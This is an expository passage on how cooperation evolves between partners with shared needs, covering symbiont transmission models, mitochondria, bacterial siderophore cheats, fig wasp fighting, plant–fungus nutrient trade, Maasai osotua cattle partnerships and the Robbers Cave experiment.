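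Vertical transmission can fail to preserve a symbiont. Shapiro and colleagues could recover no virus from 15 of the 18 populations that had received no new bacteria. A newly infected cell contains some 30 to 50 copies of the virus's DNA, but after a few divisions each cell has only 5 to 15. These are split randomly between its daughters, so some daughters get none. Twenty moves, each with a hundredfold dilution, give the bacteria time for about 133 generations. If one daughter in twenty received no copies, only about one cell in a thousand would still carry the virus by then, unless the virus sped up its host's growth or infected the cells that had lost it. The team's simulation showed that even a helpful virus can disappear when cells retain it more than 90 per cent of the time. A symbiont can therefore have a large stake in its host and still die out because the host's offspring don't reliably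 inherit it.

The virus from wells where none, few or half of the bacteria were new had also become harmful to the original strain, which now reached a lower density with it than without any virus. The virus's own hosts still grew well, and Shapiro and colleagues suggest that they had evolved to tolerate the harm it caused. If so, the health of a host that has lived with a symbiont for many generations may reflect the host's defences more than the symbiont's harmlessness.

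The result for the 100 per cent treatment is only weak evidence against the theory, because that virus changed very little and 20 days may have been too short. But the virus spread entirely by infection and, unlike the algae in the jellyfish, did not become more harmful to its hosts.

### Neighbours in the same host

Vertical transmission makes a symbiont's spread depend on its host's offspring. It also usually makes the symbionts inside one host close relatives, because they all come from the same parent, whereas infection mixes strains from many hosts. Either effect could explain why algae passed from parent to offspring remain helpful, and experiments that compare only the two routes cannot separate the two effects.

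Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, built a model that separates the two. Each symbiont puts a share *x* of its resources, between 0 and 1, into something that benefits the host, such as making a nutrient. Whatever it spends on the host it cannot spend on multiplying, so it loses ground to the other symbionts in the same host. The host is more likely to survive and has more offspring if its symbionts give more on average. The remaining quantities are these:

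- *λ* is the share of transmission that is horizontal, from 0 (all vertical) to 1 (all horizontal).
- *R* is the relatedness of the symbionts in one host, counting the symbiont itself, from 0 to 1.
- *s* describes how steeply the host's survival rises with the symbionts' help. It is not the stake, for which the letter stood earlier.
- *f* describes how steeply the host's number of offspring rises with that help.

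The host's survival helps a symbiont whichever way it spreads, but the host's offspring help it only through vertical transmission. The model therefore combines the two benefits as *S* = *f*(1 − *λ*) + *s*. The growth that a helpful symbiont gives up goes to its neighbours, and this matters only to the extent that they are not its relatives. Selection stops changing *x* when the loss from giving slightly more equals the gain:

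(1 − *R*)/(1 − *x*) = *RS*/*x*.

Solving for *x* gives the level of cooperation at which no slightly more or less helpful strain can spread:

*x* = *RS* / (*R*(*S* − 1) + 1).

In the simplest case, where *s* and *f* are both 1, symbionts with a relatedness of 0.5 give 0.50 of their resources when transmission is fully horizontal and 0.67 when it is fully vertical. With fully vertical transmission, symbionts have no future except in their host's offspring, yet they give only 0.18 if their relatedness is 0.1. At a relatedness of 1 they give everything, even when all transmission is horizontal.

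The figure of 0.18 matters most for an argument from shared fate. These symbionts depend on their host as completely as the model allows, but each does better by leaving the host's upkeep to the others. Tomasello and colleagues left the same problem unsolved for their hunters. Relatedness solves it among the symbionts, as Hamilton's rule would predict.

### When the route matters more

Leeks and colleagues compared how much cooperation changes with a small change in relatedness and with an equally small change in transmission. Transmission can have the larger effect only if three conditions hold together:

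- More than 75 per cent of transmission is horizontal.
- Help raises the host's number of offspring much more steeply than its survival, with *f* greater than 4*s*.
- Relatedness is neither 0 nor 1.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The exact requirement, found by differentiating the formula, is that *f* × *R*(1 − *R*) must be greater than *f*(1 − *λ*) + *s*. With *f* = 1, *s* = 0.1 and *R* = 0.5, for instance, the route has the larger effect only when more than 85 per cent of transmission is horizontal. The route can still matter a great deal, since with these values a change from fully horizontal to fully vertical transmission raises cooperation from 0.09 to 0.52.

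The comparison also treats a change of 0.1 in relatedness as equal to a change of 0.1 in transmission. Both scales run from 0 to 1, but nothing in biology makes their units equivalent.

In nature the transmission route affects relatedness, so Leeks and colleagues then linked the two. If *k* symbionts start each new infection, then *R* = 1/(1 + *λ*(*k* − 1)). Under fully vertical transmission, relatedness reaches 1 whatever *k* is, because each new host receives only a sample of its parent's symbionts, and after enough generations only one lineage remains. Infection from outside lowers relatedness by bringing in unrelated strains. With *s* and *f* again set to 1, the levels of cooperation are as follows.

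| Horizontal share of transmission | 1 founder | 2 founders | 10 founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When a single symbiont founds each infection, the transmission route doesn't affect cooperation. With ten founders, a small amount of horizontal transmission removes much of the cooperation. In this version of the model, the route affects cooperation mostly by changing relatedness among the symbionts, unless more than half of transmission is horizontal and help increases the host's reproduction more steeply than its survival.

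This may help explain the M13 result. A bacterium that already carries the virus resists a second infection, so the viruses in one cell are usually close relatives, even when they came from outside. Under the model, one would expect restraint from such a virus, but Shapiro and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The model assumes that even a symbiont that spreads only by infection gains from keeping its host alive. If it could spread just as well from a host that soon died, *S* would be zero under fully horizontal transmission, and cooperation would fall to zero at any relatedness below 1. The conclusion that relatedness matters more than the route of transmission therefore applies to symbionts that still need a living host.

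Leeks and colleagues also simulated individual symbionts. In many runs the population split into strains that coexisted permanently and helped to different degrees, usually with one strain giving the minimum. In one example, cooperation first settled near 0.25, as the formula predicts, before the population split between generations 2,500 and 5,000. Average cooperation was usually higher after a split, perhaps because hosts that contained only helpful symbionts survived more often, which left helpful strains living mostly with each other. Cooperation in these runs was correlated with both transmission and relatedness, and the team could not separate their effects.

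### Helpful symbionts from outside

Many useful symbionts reach their hosts horizontally, from the environment or other hosts rather than by inheritance. Each generation of bobtail squid, for example, takes up glowing bacteria from the sea. Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, describe three ways in which symbionts can both help their hosts and spread by infection.

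The same genes may affect both how well a symbiont spreads and how much it helps its host. In the squid's bacteria, strains that glow and swim well also colonise the squid well. The host may also accept helpful strains more readily. Squid, for example, may reject bacteria that are too dim. Or the symbiont may feed on its host's waste, as bacteria probably do in a marine worm that has no excretory organs. The more waste they consume, the more they multiply and the cleaner they leave the worm.

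In all three cases, a strain that helps its host more also infects more new hosts. Shapiro and Turner found that a steady supply of uninfected hosts can then make symbionts more helpful, and that vertical transmission can hinder this. If nearly every host is born with a symbiont, few uninfected hosts are left for a more helpful strain to infect. Their model allows only one symbiont per host, so it leaves out the competition between symbionts sharing a host, which Leeks and colleagues focus on.

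These partners have little of the shared fate that comes from inheritance. Instead, how many hosts a symbiont gets depends on how it treats them. Similarly, in Leimar and Bshary's simulations of vampire bats, substantial help evolved only when each bat could respond to how its partner behaved.

### Offspring that carry nothing on

A vertically transmitted symbiont benefits only from the host offspring that can pass it on. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium found in many insects, travels in eggs but not in sperm, so sons cannot transmit it. Although the bacterium depends on its host's reproduction, some strains kill the male embryos of infected mothers, about half the offspring. These deaths can leave more food for the sisters, which do pass the bacterium on.

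A host's need for its symbiont is also a poor measure of what the symbiont contributes. Gerardo and Hurst point out that a host can adapt to a microbe's presence until the host does badly without it, even if the microbe never did anything useful. Laboratory amoebae have come to depend on bacteria this way quite quickly.

Symbionts become dependent as well. Inside a host, a bacterium can lose genes for things the host already provides, and in small populations damaged genes accumulate by chance. *Buchnera* now has many proteins that work poorly, and high temperatures destabilise them. This makes the aphid more vulnerable to heat, because temperatures it might otherwise survive can disable the bacteria it needs.

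### Mitochondria

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that use oxygen to release energy from food, descend from bacteria that settled inside another cell more than a billion years ago. They are the most successful known case of vertical transmission, and almost every animal, plant and fungus depends on them. In most animals they pass only from mother to offspring. Each egg descends from cells that received a small sample of the mother's mitochondrial DNA, so the mitochondria in one body are usually nearly identical. In the model of Leeks and colleagues, these are the conditions for complete cooperation.

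But mitochondria and their host cells are far from equal partners. A free-living bacterium typically has thousands of genes, while human mitochondria have 37, of which 13 code for proteins. A human mitochondrion uses more than a thousand different proteins, and genes in the cell's nucleus code for nearly all of them.

Some of the original genes disappeared because the cell had no use for them, but many moved to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion broke down, pieces of its DNA sometimes ended up there. If the cell could make the protein from the nuclear copy of a gene and deliver it to the mitochondria, the mitochondrial copy was no longer needed, and mutations could remove it without doing harm. Very few genes moved the other way. Over time the nucleus gained control of the machinery mitochondria use to copy their DNA and divide. Cells also break down mitochondria that work badly.

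This control matters because even mitochondria can spread in ways that harm the cell. In baker's yeast, some mitochondria have lost most of their DNA and can no longer use oxygen to release energy. In certain strains, the short DNA that remains multiplies so effectively that it outcompetes healthy mitochondrial DNA when an affected cell mates with a healthy one. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the defective DNA and grow slowly.

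Plants provide a parallel to *Wolbachia*. Pollen usually doesn't pass on mitochondria, and in many species certain mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. The plant can still produce seeds, which inherit its mitochondria. Many of these species have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

Some conflicts remain between mitochondria and their hosts after more than a billion years of shared descent. The partnership lasts because each side needs the other and because the host controls how mitochondria reproduce. Their mutual dependence has become unequal, since no known mitochondrion has returned to independent life, but at least one single-celled organism lives without mitochondria, which its ancestors had.

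## Bacteria competing for iron, and plants and fungi trading nutrients

Bacteria of one species need the same food, warmth and iron, but they are not close allies, so a common metabolism is not enough to align two agents. Iron is often the hardest of these needs to meet, because most of the iron in soil and water is insoluble, and animals keep theirs bound to proteins, where bacteria cannot easily reach it. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, releases siderophores, molecules that pick up iron and make it available to cells.

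Making siderophores takes energy and materials that a cell could have used to grow, and neighbouring cells can use the iron too. Some mutants make no siderophores and use those that other cells release. Biologists call these mutants cheats, though their behaviour isn't deliberate. When iron is plentiful, cheats outgrow producers because they don't use resources to make siderophores. When iron is scarce, cultures with producers grow denser than cultures of cheats alone, but cheats grow better beside producers than on their own. Producers therefore help the whole group grow but become a smaller share of it.

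### Who competes with whom

Bacteria that don't move far live among their relatives, so the cells they help are also their nearest rivals for food. In 2004 biologists in Edinburgh and Bath reported an experiment that separately varied relatedness and the scale of competition, meaning how much an organism competes with its neighbours (local) rather than with the population at large (global).

Each population lived in 12 tubes of iron-poor liquid and began with equal numbers of producers and cheats. To create high relatedness, the team started each tube from one clone, so each tube held only producers or only cheats. To create low relatedness, they started each tube from two clones, which often put producers and cheats together.

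The bacteria grew for a day, about seven generations, and the team chose founders for the next set of tubes. For global competition, they mixed all 12 cultures and picked founders at random, so tubes with more bacteria supplied more founders. For local competition, they took equal numbers from every tube, so a bacterium could gain only by outgrowing others in its own tube. They did this six times, with four populations in each of the four treatments.

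The producers' share rose only when relatedness was high and competition was global. It did not change significantly when relatedness was high but competition was local, and the cheats' share rose in both treatments with low relatedness. Relatedness, the scale of competition and the interaction between them explained 94 per cent of the variation in the producers' final share.

Suppose a tube of producers grows to 200 cells while a tube of cheats grows to 100. If the experimenters mix the tubes, two thirds of the next founders will be producers. If they take 50 cells from each tube, half will be producers, as before, so the extra growth from the siderophores does not increase the producers' share. When producers and cheats grow in the same tube, the cheats' share of that tube increases under either procedure. The bacteria needed the same iron in all four treatments, so that shared need cannot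 explain why producers spread in only one.

### Taylor's cancellation result

Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, can account for competition between neighbours if *b* counts only what is left of the benefit after the extra offspring have displaced others. Let *B* be the benefit before this happens and *a* the share of competition that is local, from 0 to 1. Then

*b* = *B* − *a*(*B* − *c*).

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, selection favours helping at any relatedness above 0.2 when competition is global. When half of competition is local, relatedness must exceed one third. When all of it is local, relatedness would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The size of the benefit, *B*, then no longer matters, because every offspring a neighbour gains takes the place of another neighbour's.

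*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) derives the right condition another way, by measuring relatedness against local competitors instead of the whole population. If all of an individual's local competitors are its brothers, helping one brother harms another who is just as closely related.

In many species, how far young animals move affects both how closely related neighbours are and how much they compete. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) examines which effect is stronger, using a model in which each patch has room for a fixed number of breeding females. Some of each female's daughters stay on the patch where they were born, and the rest leave for distant patches. When more daughters stay, neighbours are more closely related but also compete more with each other for places.

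Suppose five females that reproduce without mating share a patch, and half of all daughters stay. One female gives up 1 offspring so that the patch gains 5, one for each female, including herself. Her average relatedness to the young born on the patch, counting her own, is 0.25. The extra young are therefore worth 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 to her, so she seems to gain 0.25 after subtracting the 1 she gave up.

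But the patch now produces four more daughters than it would have done. Two of them stay and take breeding places from two others. On average, one of those two was born on the patch, and the helper's relatedness to her is 0.25. Losing her wipes out the profit. The same thing happens at other rates of staying:

| Share of daughters that stay | Average relatedness on the patch | Helper's profit before competition | Loss from displaced relatives |
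|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nine in ten | 0.57 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

The helper neither gains nor loses in any row because her share of the benefit equals what she gives up to help. If the total benefit were 4, she would lose at every rate. Selection therefore favours help among these females only when the helper gets back more than she gives up, just as it would among strangers.

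The result depends on the fixed number of places and on when the help occurs. If a patch could support more females when its inhabitants helped each other, the extra offspring would not have to displace anyone. Taylor found that selection can favour altruism among young that help each other just before they disperse, because the benefit then spreads beyond the patch. In the global treatments of the iron experiment, the bacteria likewise shared iron inside a tube before the experimenters mixed the tubes.

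### Fig wasps

The wingless males of many fig wasp species compete only locally, because they hatch inside a fig, mate there with winged females, and never leave. In some species the males have armour and huge jaws that can cut off a rival's head, while in others they do not fight at all. The number of mothers that lay eggs in one fig also varies between species, so a male's rivals may be mostly brothers or mostly strangers.

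Hamilton expected males to fight less when they were brothers. West, Pen and Griffin explain in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* why later theory predicts no such difference. If a male spares a brother, the brother's extra matings come at the expense of other males in the fig, who are on average as closely related to the first male as the brother is.

West and colleagues tested this with 25 species from seven kinds of Malaysian fig. They scored each male's injuries from 0.5 for a lost antenna up to 8 for the loss of a head. They estimated relatedness from the share of males in each brood, since a mother who lays alone in a fig needs only a few sons to mate with her daughters. After allowing for common ancestry between species, they found no significant link between injuries and relatedness. Males had fewer injuries in species where more females developed in each fig, probably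 because a male who lost one mate could find another. The number of females accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in average injury.

Cook, Reuter and colleagues, in *Fighting in fig wasps*, list other reasons why injuries might not reflect relatedness. Males may be unable to recognise their brothers, or brothers may seldom share a fig. Even if males cannot recognise their brothers, they could still evolve to be gentler in species where most rivals are brothers, as Hamilton expected. The second explanation is harder to rule out because West's team inferred relatedness from sex ratios rather than measuring it directly. But brothers do sometimes fight. Nelson and Greeff describe such fights in wasps that pollinate figs, and find them surprising because mothers of these species have far more daughters than sons, which should leave the sons less to fight over.

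### When iron is scarcer

Cheats do best when iron is scarce, which is also when siderophores are most useful. *Community composition drives siderophore dynamics in multispecies bacterial communities* explains that cells make more siderophores when iron runs short, so cooperating uses more of their resources and the advantage of cheating grows.

Siderophores can also keep iron from a competitor by binding it in a form the competitor cannot take up, as Schiessl, Janssen and colleagues (2017) describe in *Magnitude and Mechanism of Siderophore-Mediated Competition at Low Iron Solubility*. *Siderophore interactions drive the ability of Pseudomonas spp. consortia to protect tomato* reports that, when iron was scarce, the siderophores of one *Pseudomonas* strain slowed the growth of another in 18 of 42 pairings and increased it in 12.

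Cheats do not always take over. In *Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil*, Luján, Gómez and Buckling (2015) grew a related bacterium in compost and found that cheats spread when they were rare but could not displace the producers. Cheats did better when the compost was shaken with water, which suggests that in undisturbed soil more of the benefit stays near the cells that make the siderophores.

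### Carbon for phosphorus

Plants make sugar from air and light, but their roots often have trouble getting enough phosphorus. Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi grow inside roots and spread fine threads through the surrounding soil. The fungi are good at collecting phosphorus but depend on plants for all their carbon. Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth*, report that about 70 per cent of plant species partner with these fungi. The fungi can supply up to 80 per cent of a plant's phosphorus and receive on average about 6 per cent of the carbon the plant takes from the air.

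Plants and fungi both need carbon and phosphorus, but trade is worthwhile because each finds a different one hard to get. Suppose a plant that uses one unit of carbon to grow roots collects 2 units of phosphorus, while a fungus that uses the same amount to grow threads collects 10. If the plant gives the fungus one unit of carbon for 5 units of phosphorus, it gets 3 more than it could have collected alone. The fungus uses half a unit of carbon to collect that phosphorus and keeps the other half. Both gain at any exchange rate between 2 and 10 units of phosphorus per unit of carbon.

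But a fungus would do better if it took the carbon and kept the phosphorus. Toby Kiers, a biologist in Amsterdam, and her colleagues published experiments in 2011 on what might prevent this. Discover's *The world’s biggest market (and it’s underground)* describes how they kept barrel clover, a small legume, in air whose carbon dioxide contained a heavier form of carbon. They then followed that carbon from the plant into its fungi. Milius explains in *Plants and fungi recognize generous trading partners* that they measured how much of it ended up in each fungus's RNA.

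Plants sent more carbon to *Glomus intraradices*, which delivers plenty of nutrients, than to two close relatives that deliver less, even when the fungi shared one root. Since species differ in many ways, a second experiment compared two fungi of the same species, one with a rich supply of phosphorus and the other with none. The roots sent more carbon to the one with phosphorus. In a third experiment, a fungus connected to two sets of roots sent more phosphorus to the set that had more carbon.

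Kiers and her colleagues concluded that the partnership works like a market in which plants and fungi can both favour better suppliers. Most plants and most fungi have several partners, whereas the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in a legume's roots are confined to one plant. Barclay calculated that replaceable partners have less reason to give each other unseen help, but here being replaceable could discourage cheating. The fungi on one root also need the same things, and their competition for carbon gives the plant alternatives.

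### Payment or surplus?

Other biologists doubt that plants give fungi sugar in return for phosphorus. A plant that is short of nutrients cannot grow much, even if it has sugar to spare. On the "surplus carbon" view, the spare sugar flows to whatever uses it. A fungus with plenty of phosphorus may grow faster and so draw more sugar, which would produce the result Kiers found even if the plant never responded to what the fungus delivered.

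Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?* and found that it fits the surplus view better. If plants gave up carbon they needed in exchange for nutrients, those that grow worse with fungi should be the ones that give away the most carbon. Bunn and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found that growth depended on the amount of nutrients the plants received, not on the amount of carbon they gave. They leave open the possibility that researchers will yet find a mechanism that directly links the two flows.

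*Digging Deeper* reviews a study of pine trees, which have a different type of root fungus, that also suggests caution. Root tips with more nitrogen received more carbon, as reciprocal reward would predict. But the same was true of tips with no fungus, so the tree may simply send carbon to wherever there is nitrogen.

Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026), in *From invitation to eviction*, accept that plants can allocate more carbon to fungi that contribute more. But they reserve the word "sanction" for treatment that leaves a poor supplier with less growth or fewer offspring, and preferential allocation alone does not show such an effect. They also find too little evidence that plants judge what a fungus delivers at each point of contact. Plants build and dismantle these contacts, but dismantling one does not necessarily punish the fungus, which may remain connected elsewhere.

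In the newest measurements, Bisot and colleagues tracked the flows of both carbon and phosphorus over time. They used a robot to photograph fungal networks growing from carrot roots, typically every two hours. They used the volume of a network's threads to estimate how much carbon it had used, and the threads' surface area to estimate how much phosphorus it had delivered, after calibrating the phosphorus estimate with chemical measurements. As the networks grew, their carbon use rose up to tenfold, and on average the phosphorus they delivered was roughly proportional to the carbon they received.

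A steady exchange rate would produce this pattern, but so would a fungus that simply used carbon to grow threads, which then absorbed phosphorus. The dispute matters because the partnership would last for a different reason under each view. If the carbon is surplus, a plant loses little by feeding a fungus that supplies little phosphorus, but then something else must explain why fungi that keep more phosphorus for themselves don't take over.

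### Plants that can get their own phosphorus

On either view, trade should shrink when a plant can get phosphorus elsewhere. Ji and Bever (2016), in *Plant preferential allocation and fungal reward decline with soil phosphorus*, divided a plant's roots between two fungi and labelled carbon and phosphorus with three radioactive isotopes. As soil phosphorus increased, the plant favoured the better fungus less, and the fungi gave less in return.

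Grassland communities do not always follow this pattern. For a similar amount of carbon, fungi from phosphorus-rich soils have supplied a larger share of their plants' phosphorus than fungi from poorer soils. Need also varies within a single fungal network. In *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus* (2019), Whiteside, Werner and colleagues found that fungi moved phosphorus from rich patches to poor ones. This may benefit the fungus, because it gains more from its phosphorus wherever a plant gives more carbon in exchange.

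*Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* models what happens when a plant takes up more phosphorus by itself. The plant sends the fungus less carbon, so the fungus gains less by delivering phosphorus and delivers less. The plant then relies on the fungus even less and cuts its carbon again. Trade collapses once the plant's own phosphorus uptake passes a certain level. In the model, fungi can prevent this by restricting how much phosphorus the plant takes directly from the soil. Like the laboratory amoebae that came to depend on bacteria, a plant could then need its partner partly because of changes the partner had caused.

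The iron and phosphorus cases differ in more than the partners' needs. Siderophores benefit any nearby cell, while a plant passes carbon to particular fungi, so cheating is easier among the bacteria. We therefore cannot conclude from the comparison that different needs favour cooperation in general, but it does show that agents with the same needs can become rivals when supplies run short, as people and data centres might over electricity. Different needs can create gains from trade, but only while each side has something the other cannot get as easily by itself.

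## Maasai cattle partners and human groups facing a common loss

Maasai herders in East Africa all need cattle, but they can still gain from helping each other if they run short at different times. Disease can ruin one herd in a year when another is thriving. Bacteria, by contrast, compete for the iron they all need.

### Osotua and debt

Many Maasai herders have partners they can turn to in a bad year. They call the partnership *osotua*, their word for an umbilical cord. Herders ask a partner for animals only when in need, and only for as many as they need. The partner gives the animals if this doesn't endanger the partner's own household.

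*Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* (Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues, 2019) describes how these partnerships form. Maasai parents encourage their children to make friends, and to share food and exchange small presents with them. Friends who come to trust each other may later agree to become osotua partners, and most people have several. The bond is supposed to last forever, and children carry it on after their parents die.

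An osotua gift creates no debt. If one partner is always the needier, cattle may go in one direction for decades. Maasai consider it wrong even to use the verb "to pay" for such a gift. They also lend animals, under a separate arrangement called *esile*, or debt. Someone who needs an animal of a particular colour for a ceremony can borrow one and owes an animal worth at least as much. If the borrower never repays, the lender may forgive the debt but from then on call the borrower by a name meaning "one whose debt I have forgiven".

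Giving to anyone in need invites people to ask when they aren't in need, or to refuse when they could give. Cattle are hard to hide, which helps. Herders can look poorer than they are by placing animals they own in someone else's herd. But *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) reports livestock counts for 183 Mukogodo Maasai in Kenya, and the number of animals in a herd had a correlation of 0.98 with the number its keeper owned. Herders might also take foolish risks if they know that a partner will make up their losses, but Maasai expect osotua partners to look after their herds responsibly.

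### Two herds of seventy

Aktipis and her colleagues compared the two arrangements in a computer simulation. Each run has two households of about six people, and each household starts with 70 animals. A household needs at least 64 animals to live on, and no herd can grow beyond 600. Herds grow by an average of 3.4 per cent a year and occasionally suffer losses.

Under the need-based rule, a household with fewer than 64 animals asks for the number it lacks. The other household gives as many of these as it can without its own herd falling below 64. Under the debt rule, a household asks in the same circumstances, but the other gives only if the first has no unpaid debt and has not been too slow to repay in the past. The giver also gives no more than a credit limit allows.

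The text of the paper probably swaps two figures when it puts the likelihood of a loss at 30 per cent and its severity at 10 per cent. Aktipis and colleagues vary the yearly chance of a loss only up to 20 per cent. *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks* (Hao, Armbruster and Hütt, 2015), which reuses the rules of an earlier osotua model by Aktipis, assumes that a loss takes about 30 per cent of a herd. It spreads 500 losses over 100 herds and 50 years, or about one loss per herd every ten years.

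Either way, a herd loses an average of 3 per cent a year, slightly less than it grows. But the size of a single loss matters a great deal to a household near the minimum of 64 animals. A 10 per cent loss reduces a herd of 70 to 63, one below the minimum. A 30 per cent loss reduces it to 49, and at normal growth the household would need eight years to get back to 64 without help.

Herds survived longest when both households gave according to need, less long when they kept track of debts, and for the shortest time when they never transferred animals. Aktipis and colleagues also ran each arrangement 10,000 times to measure how closely the survival times of a pair's two herds matched, and they measured how unequal wealth became.

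| Arrangement | Correlation between the herds' survival times | Inequality (0 = equal, 1 = one household owns everything) |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers | −0.01 | 0.576 |
| Debt-keeping | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| Need-based giving | 0.54 | 0.418 |

Without transfers, the correlation is practically zero because the program draws each herd's losses separately. The two households face no common risk, and their fates become linked only because they help each other. A gift saves one herd and makes the other smaller, and a partner who survives can help in a later year.

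In the simulation, shared fate results from cooperation, while the usual argument is that shared fate leads to cooperation. The programmers chose the rules of giving in advance, so shared fate did not make the pairs generous. But someone who saw only the herds would find that the pairs with the most closely matched fates were also the most generous, and might wrongly conclude that their shared fate was the cause.

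Aktipis and colleagues then made the partners less reliable. Need-based giving beat debt-keeping only when partners who could help did so at least 80 per cent of the time. Below that level, neither rule consistently did better than no transfers. The choice of rule also made no difference when losses were very mild, because all the herds survived, or very severe, because all of them died. Need-based giving had its clearest advantage when a loss took 20 to 30 per cent of a herd, or when losses struck in 5 to 10 per cent of years.

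Keeping track of who owes what makes more sense when people can predict their needs. Two farmers whose crops ripen in different months can exchange a week's work every year, and each will notice if the other doesn't turn up. But when nobody can tell who will need help next, a herder who cuts off a partner over an unpaid debt may lose the only person able to help in a later crisis.

### When both herds fall together

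Suppose two osotua partners have 90 animals each, one in the lowlands and one in the highlands. Disease kills 40 per cent of the lowland herd, leaving 54. The highland herder gives 10 animals and keeps 80, so both households have enough to live on.

If a drought kills 40 per cent of both herds, each herder is left with 54 animals, 10 fewer than the household needs. Together they own 108, but the two households need 128. Giving moves cattle between herds without adding any, so no rule of sharing can save both households.

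Aktipis and colleagues expect that when everyone's needs arise at the same time, neither kind of transfer would benefit the giver, except perhaps between close relatives. Maasai seem to choose partners with this problem in mind. People in the lowlands, where drought is the greater danger, look for partners in the wetter highlands, and highlanders look for partners in the lowlands. The best partner is therefore someone with the same needs but different exposure to risk. Similarly, people can restore AI systems after a failure only if the failure has not disabled them too.

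For nearly two decades around the end of the nineteenth century, drought and epidemics killed people and cattle across Maasai country. The Maasai call this period *Emutai*, the wiping out. Relations between Maasai groups broke down, and they fought a civil war.

A famine can stop people from sharing without ending their disposition to share. In the 1960s the anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik of north-eastern Uganda while they were starving. He saw hardly any sharing, even between close relatives, and took this to be part of their culture. Cathryn Townsend and her colleagues later found that the Ik prize generosity and routinely give to people in need when they have anything to give.

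Hao and colleagues studied common disasters in a larger simulation, with 100 herders who had an average of four partners each. They kept the expected number of disasters the same and changed only their timing and location. When disasters were bunched into the same years, fewer herds survived. When disasters kept hitting the same places, more herds survived, even among herders without partners, because later disasters often struck places where earlier ones had already killed the herds.

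Partnerships raised survival by more than half in these simulations, and networks with more links between distant herders did better under every pattern of disaster. Hao and colleagues had no evidence about the shape of real osotua networks and assumed one, so the size of these effects may not apply to the Maasai.

### Agreeing on a rule

In the simulation, a herd's survival also depends on which rule the herder's partner follows. Cronk and colleagues report the percentage of herders whose herds survive 50 years under each combination of rules.

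| | Partner gives by need | Partner keeps debts |
|---|---|---|
| Herder gives by need | 30 | 23 |
| Herder keeps debts | 29.5 | 25 |

They compare this to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both do best if they hunt the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to go after a hare should hunt a hare too. Likewise, a herder does slightly better by giving freely if the partner does too, and somewhat better by keeping accounts if the partner does.

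The herder therefore has to guess. If *q* is the probability that the partner gives by need, giving by need is the better choice when

30*q* + 23(1 − *q*) > 29.5*q* + 25(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be greater than 0.8. Even a herder who is certain of a generous partner gains only half a percentage point by being generous in return, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The two households do better as a pair under the need-based rule, but a herder who cared only about his own herd would have little incentive to prefer generosity to bookkeeping.

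The herder's stake in the partner could add to this incentive. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) links need-based giving to the stake rule by treating relative need as the ratio of benefit to cost. If the partner needs an animal ten times as badly as the giver does, a stake of just over one tenth is enough to favor giving. But the cattle simulation doesn't calculate anyone's stake, and its herders give because their rule requires it.

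Cronk and colleagues tested whether hearing of such a rule would make people give more freely. They had 198 students at Rutgers University play a game in anonymous pairs. Each player had a stock of resources that grew and shrank unpredictably, and earned money by harvesting some of it. A player whose stock stayed below a minimum for three periods was out of the game. Players could see each other's stocks and ask each other for help.

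Forty of the students played without reading a text first. The others read either a description of osotua or a very similar text about ranchers in the American West who share hay. Those who read either text agreed to more requests and gave more in response. They also accepted larger imbalances between what they gave and what they received, and more often gave again to a partner who hadn't returned an earlier gift.

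All the players depended materially on their partners in the same way, so that dependence cannot explain why some were more generous. The texts may have worked by suggesting what the experimenters wanted, especially since the students knew they would be quizzed on the texts. But people in a herding community also learn what others expect of them, and the experiment shows that these expectations can change how people treat a partner whose survival affects their own.

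### Two groups of boys and a water tank

When both herds are too small, neither herder can help the other. But if a disaster strikes everyone and ending it takes labour rather than cattle, people may still be able to end it together. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif set up such a case in the summer of 1954, when his team took 22 boys aged about eleven to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys didn't know they were taking part in an experiment.

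For about the first week, the staff kept the boys in two separate groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The groups then competed in a tournament in which only the winning side got a trophy, medals and pocket knives. Each group could win only if the other lost, so each had a negative stake in the other's success. The boys burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins, and they threw food when the staff brought them together for meals and films.

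Sherif then gave the two groups problems that affected both of them. The staff secretly shut off the drinking water and stuffed sacking into the tap on the tank. The thirsty boys searched the water line and worked together to clear the tap. On another day both groups pulled on a rope to start a truck that was supposed to fetch their food. The boys went back to insulting each other after the first of these jobs, but their hostility gradually faded. Immediately after the tournament, about 6 per cent of the Rattlers' choices of friends were Eagles, and by the end of the camp about 36 per cent were. The share of the Eagles' choices that were Rattlers rose from about 8 to 23 per cent.

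The boys had needed the same water and food all along, even while they were fighting. The staff changed what the boys had to do to get them. Sherif looked for goals that both groups badly wanted and that neither could reach alone, so he combined common exposure with mutual dependence. The truck fits this description better than the tap, which a few boys could presumably have cleared by themselves. The tank was also full. If it had held enough water for only one group, thirst might have given the boys another reason to fight.

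Sherif studied only one pair of groups at Robbers Cave, so he had no comparison pair that went through the tournament but wasn't given shared problems afterwards. Some of the hostility might have faded anyway once the boys stopped competing for knives.

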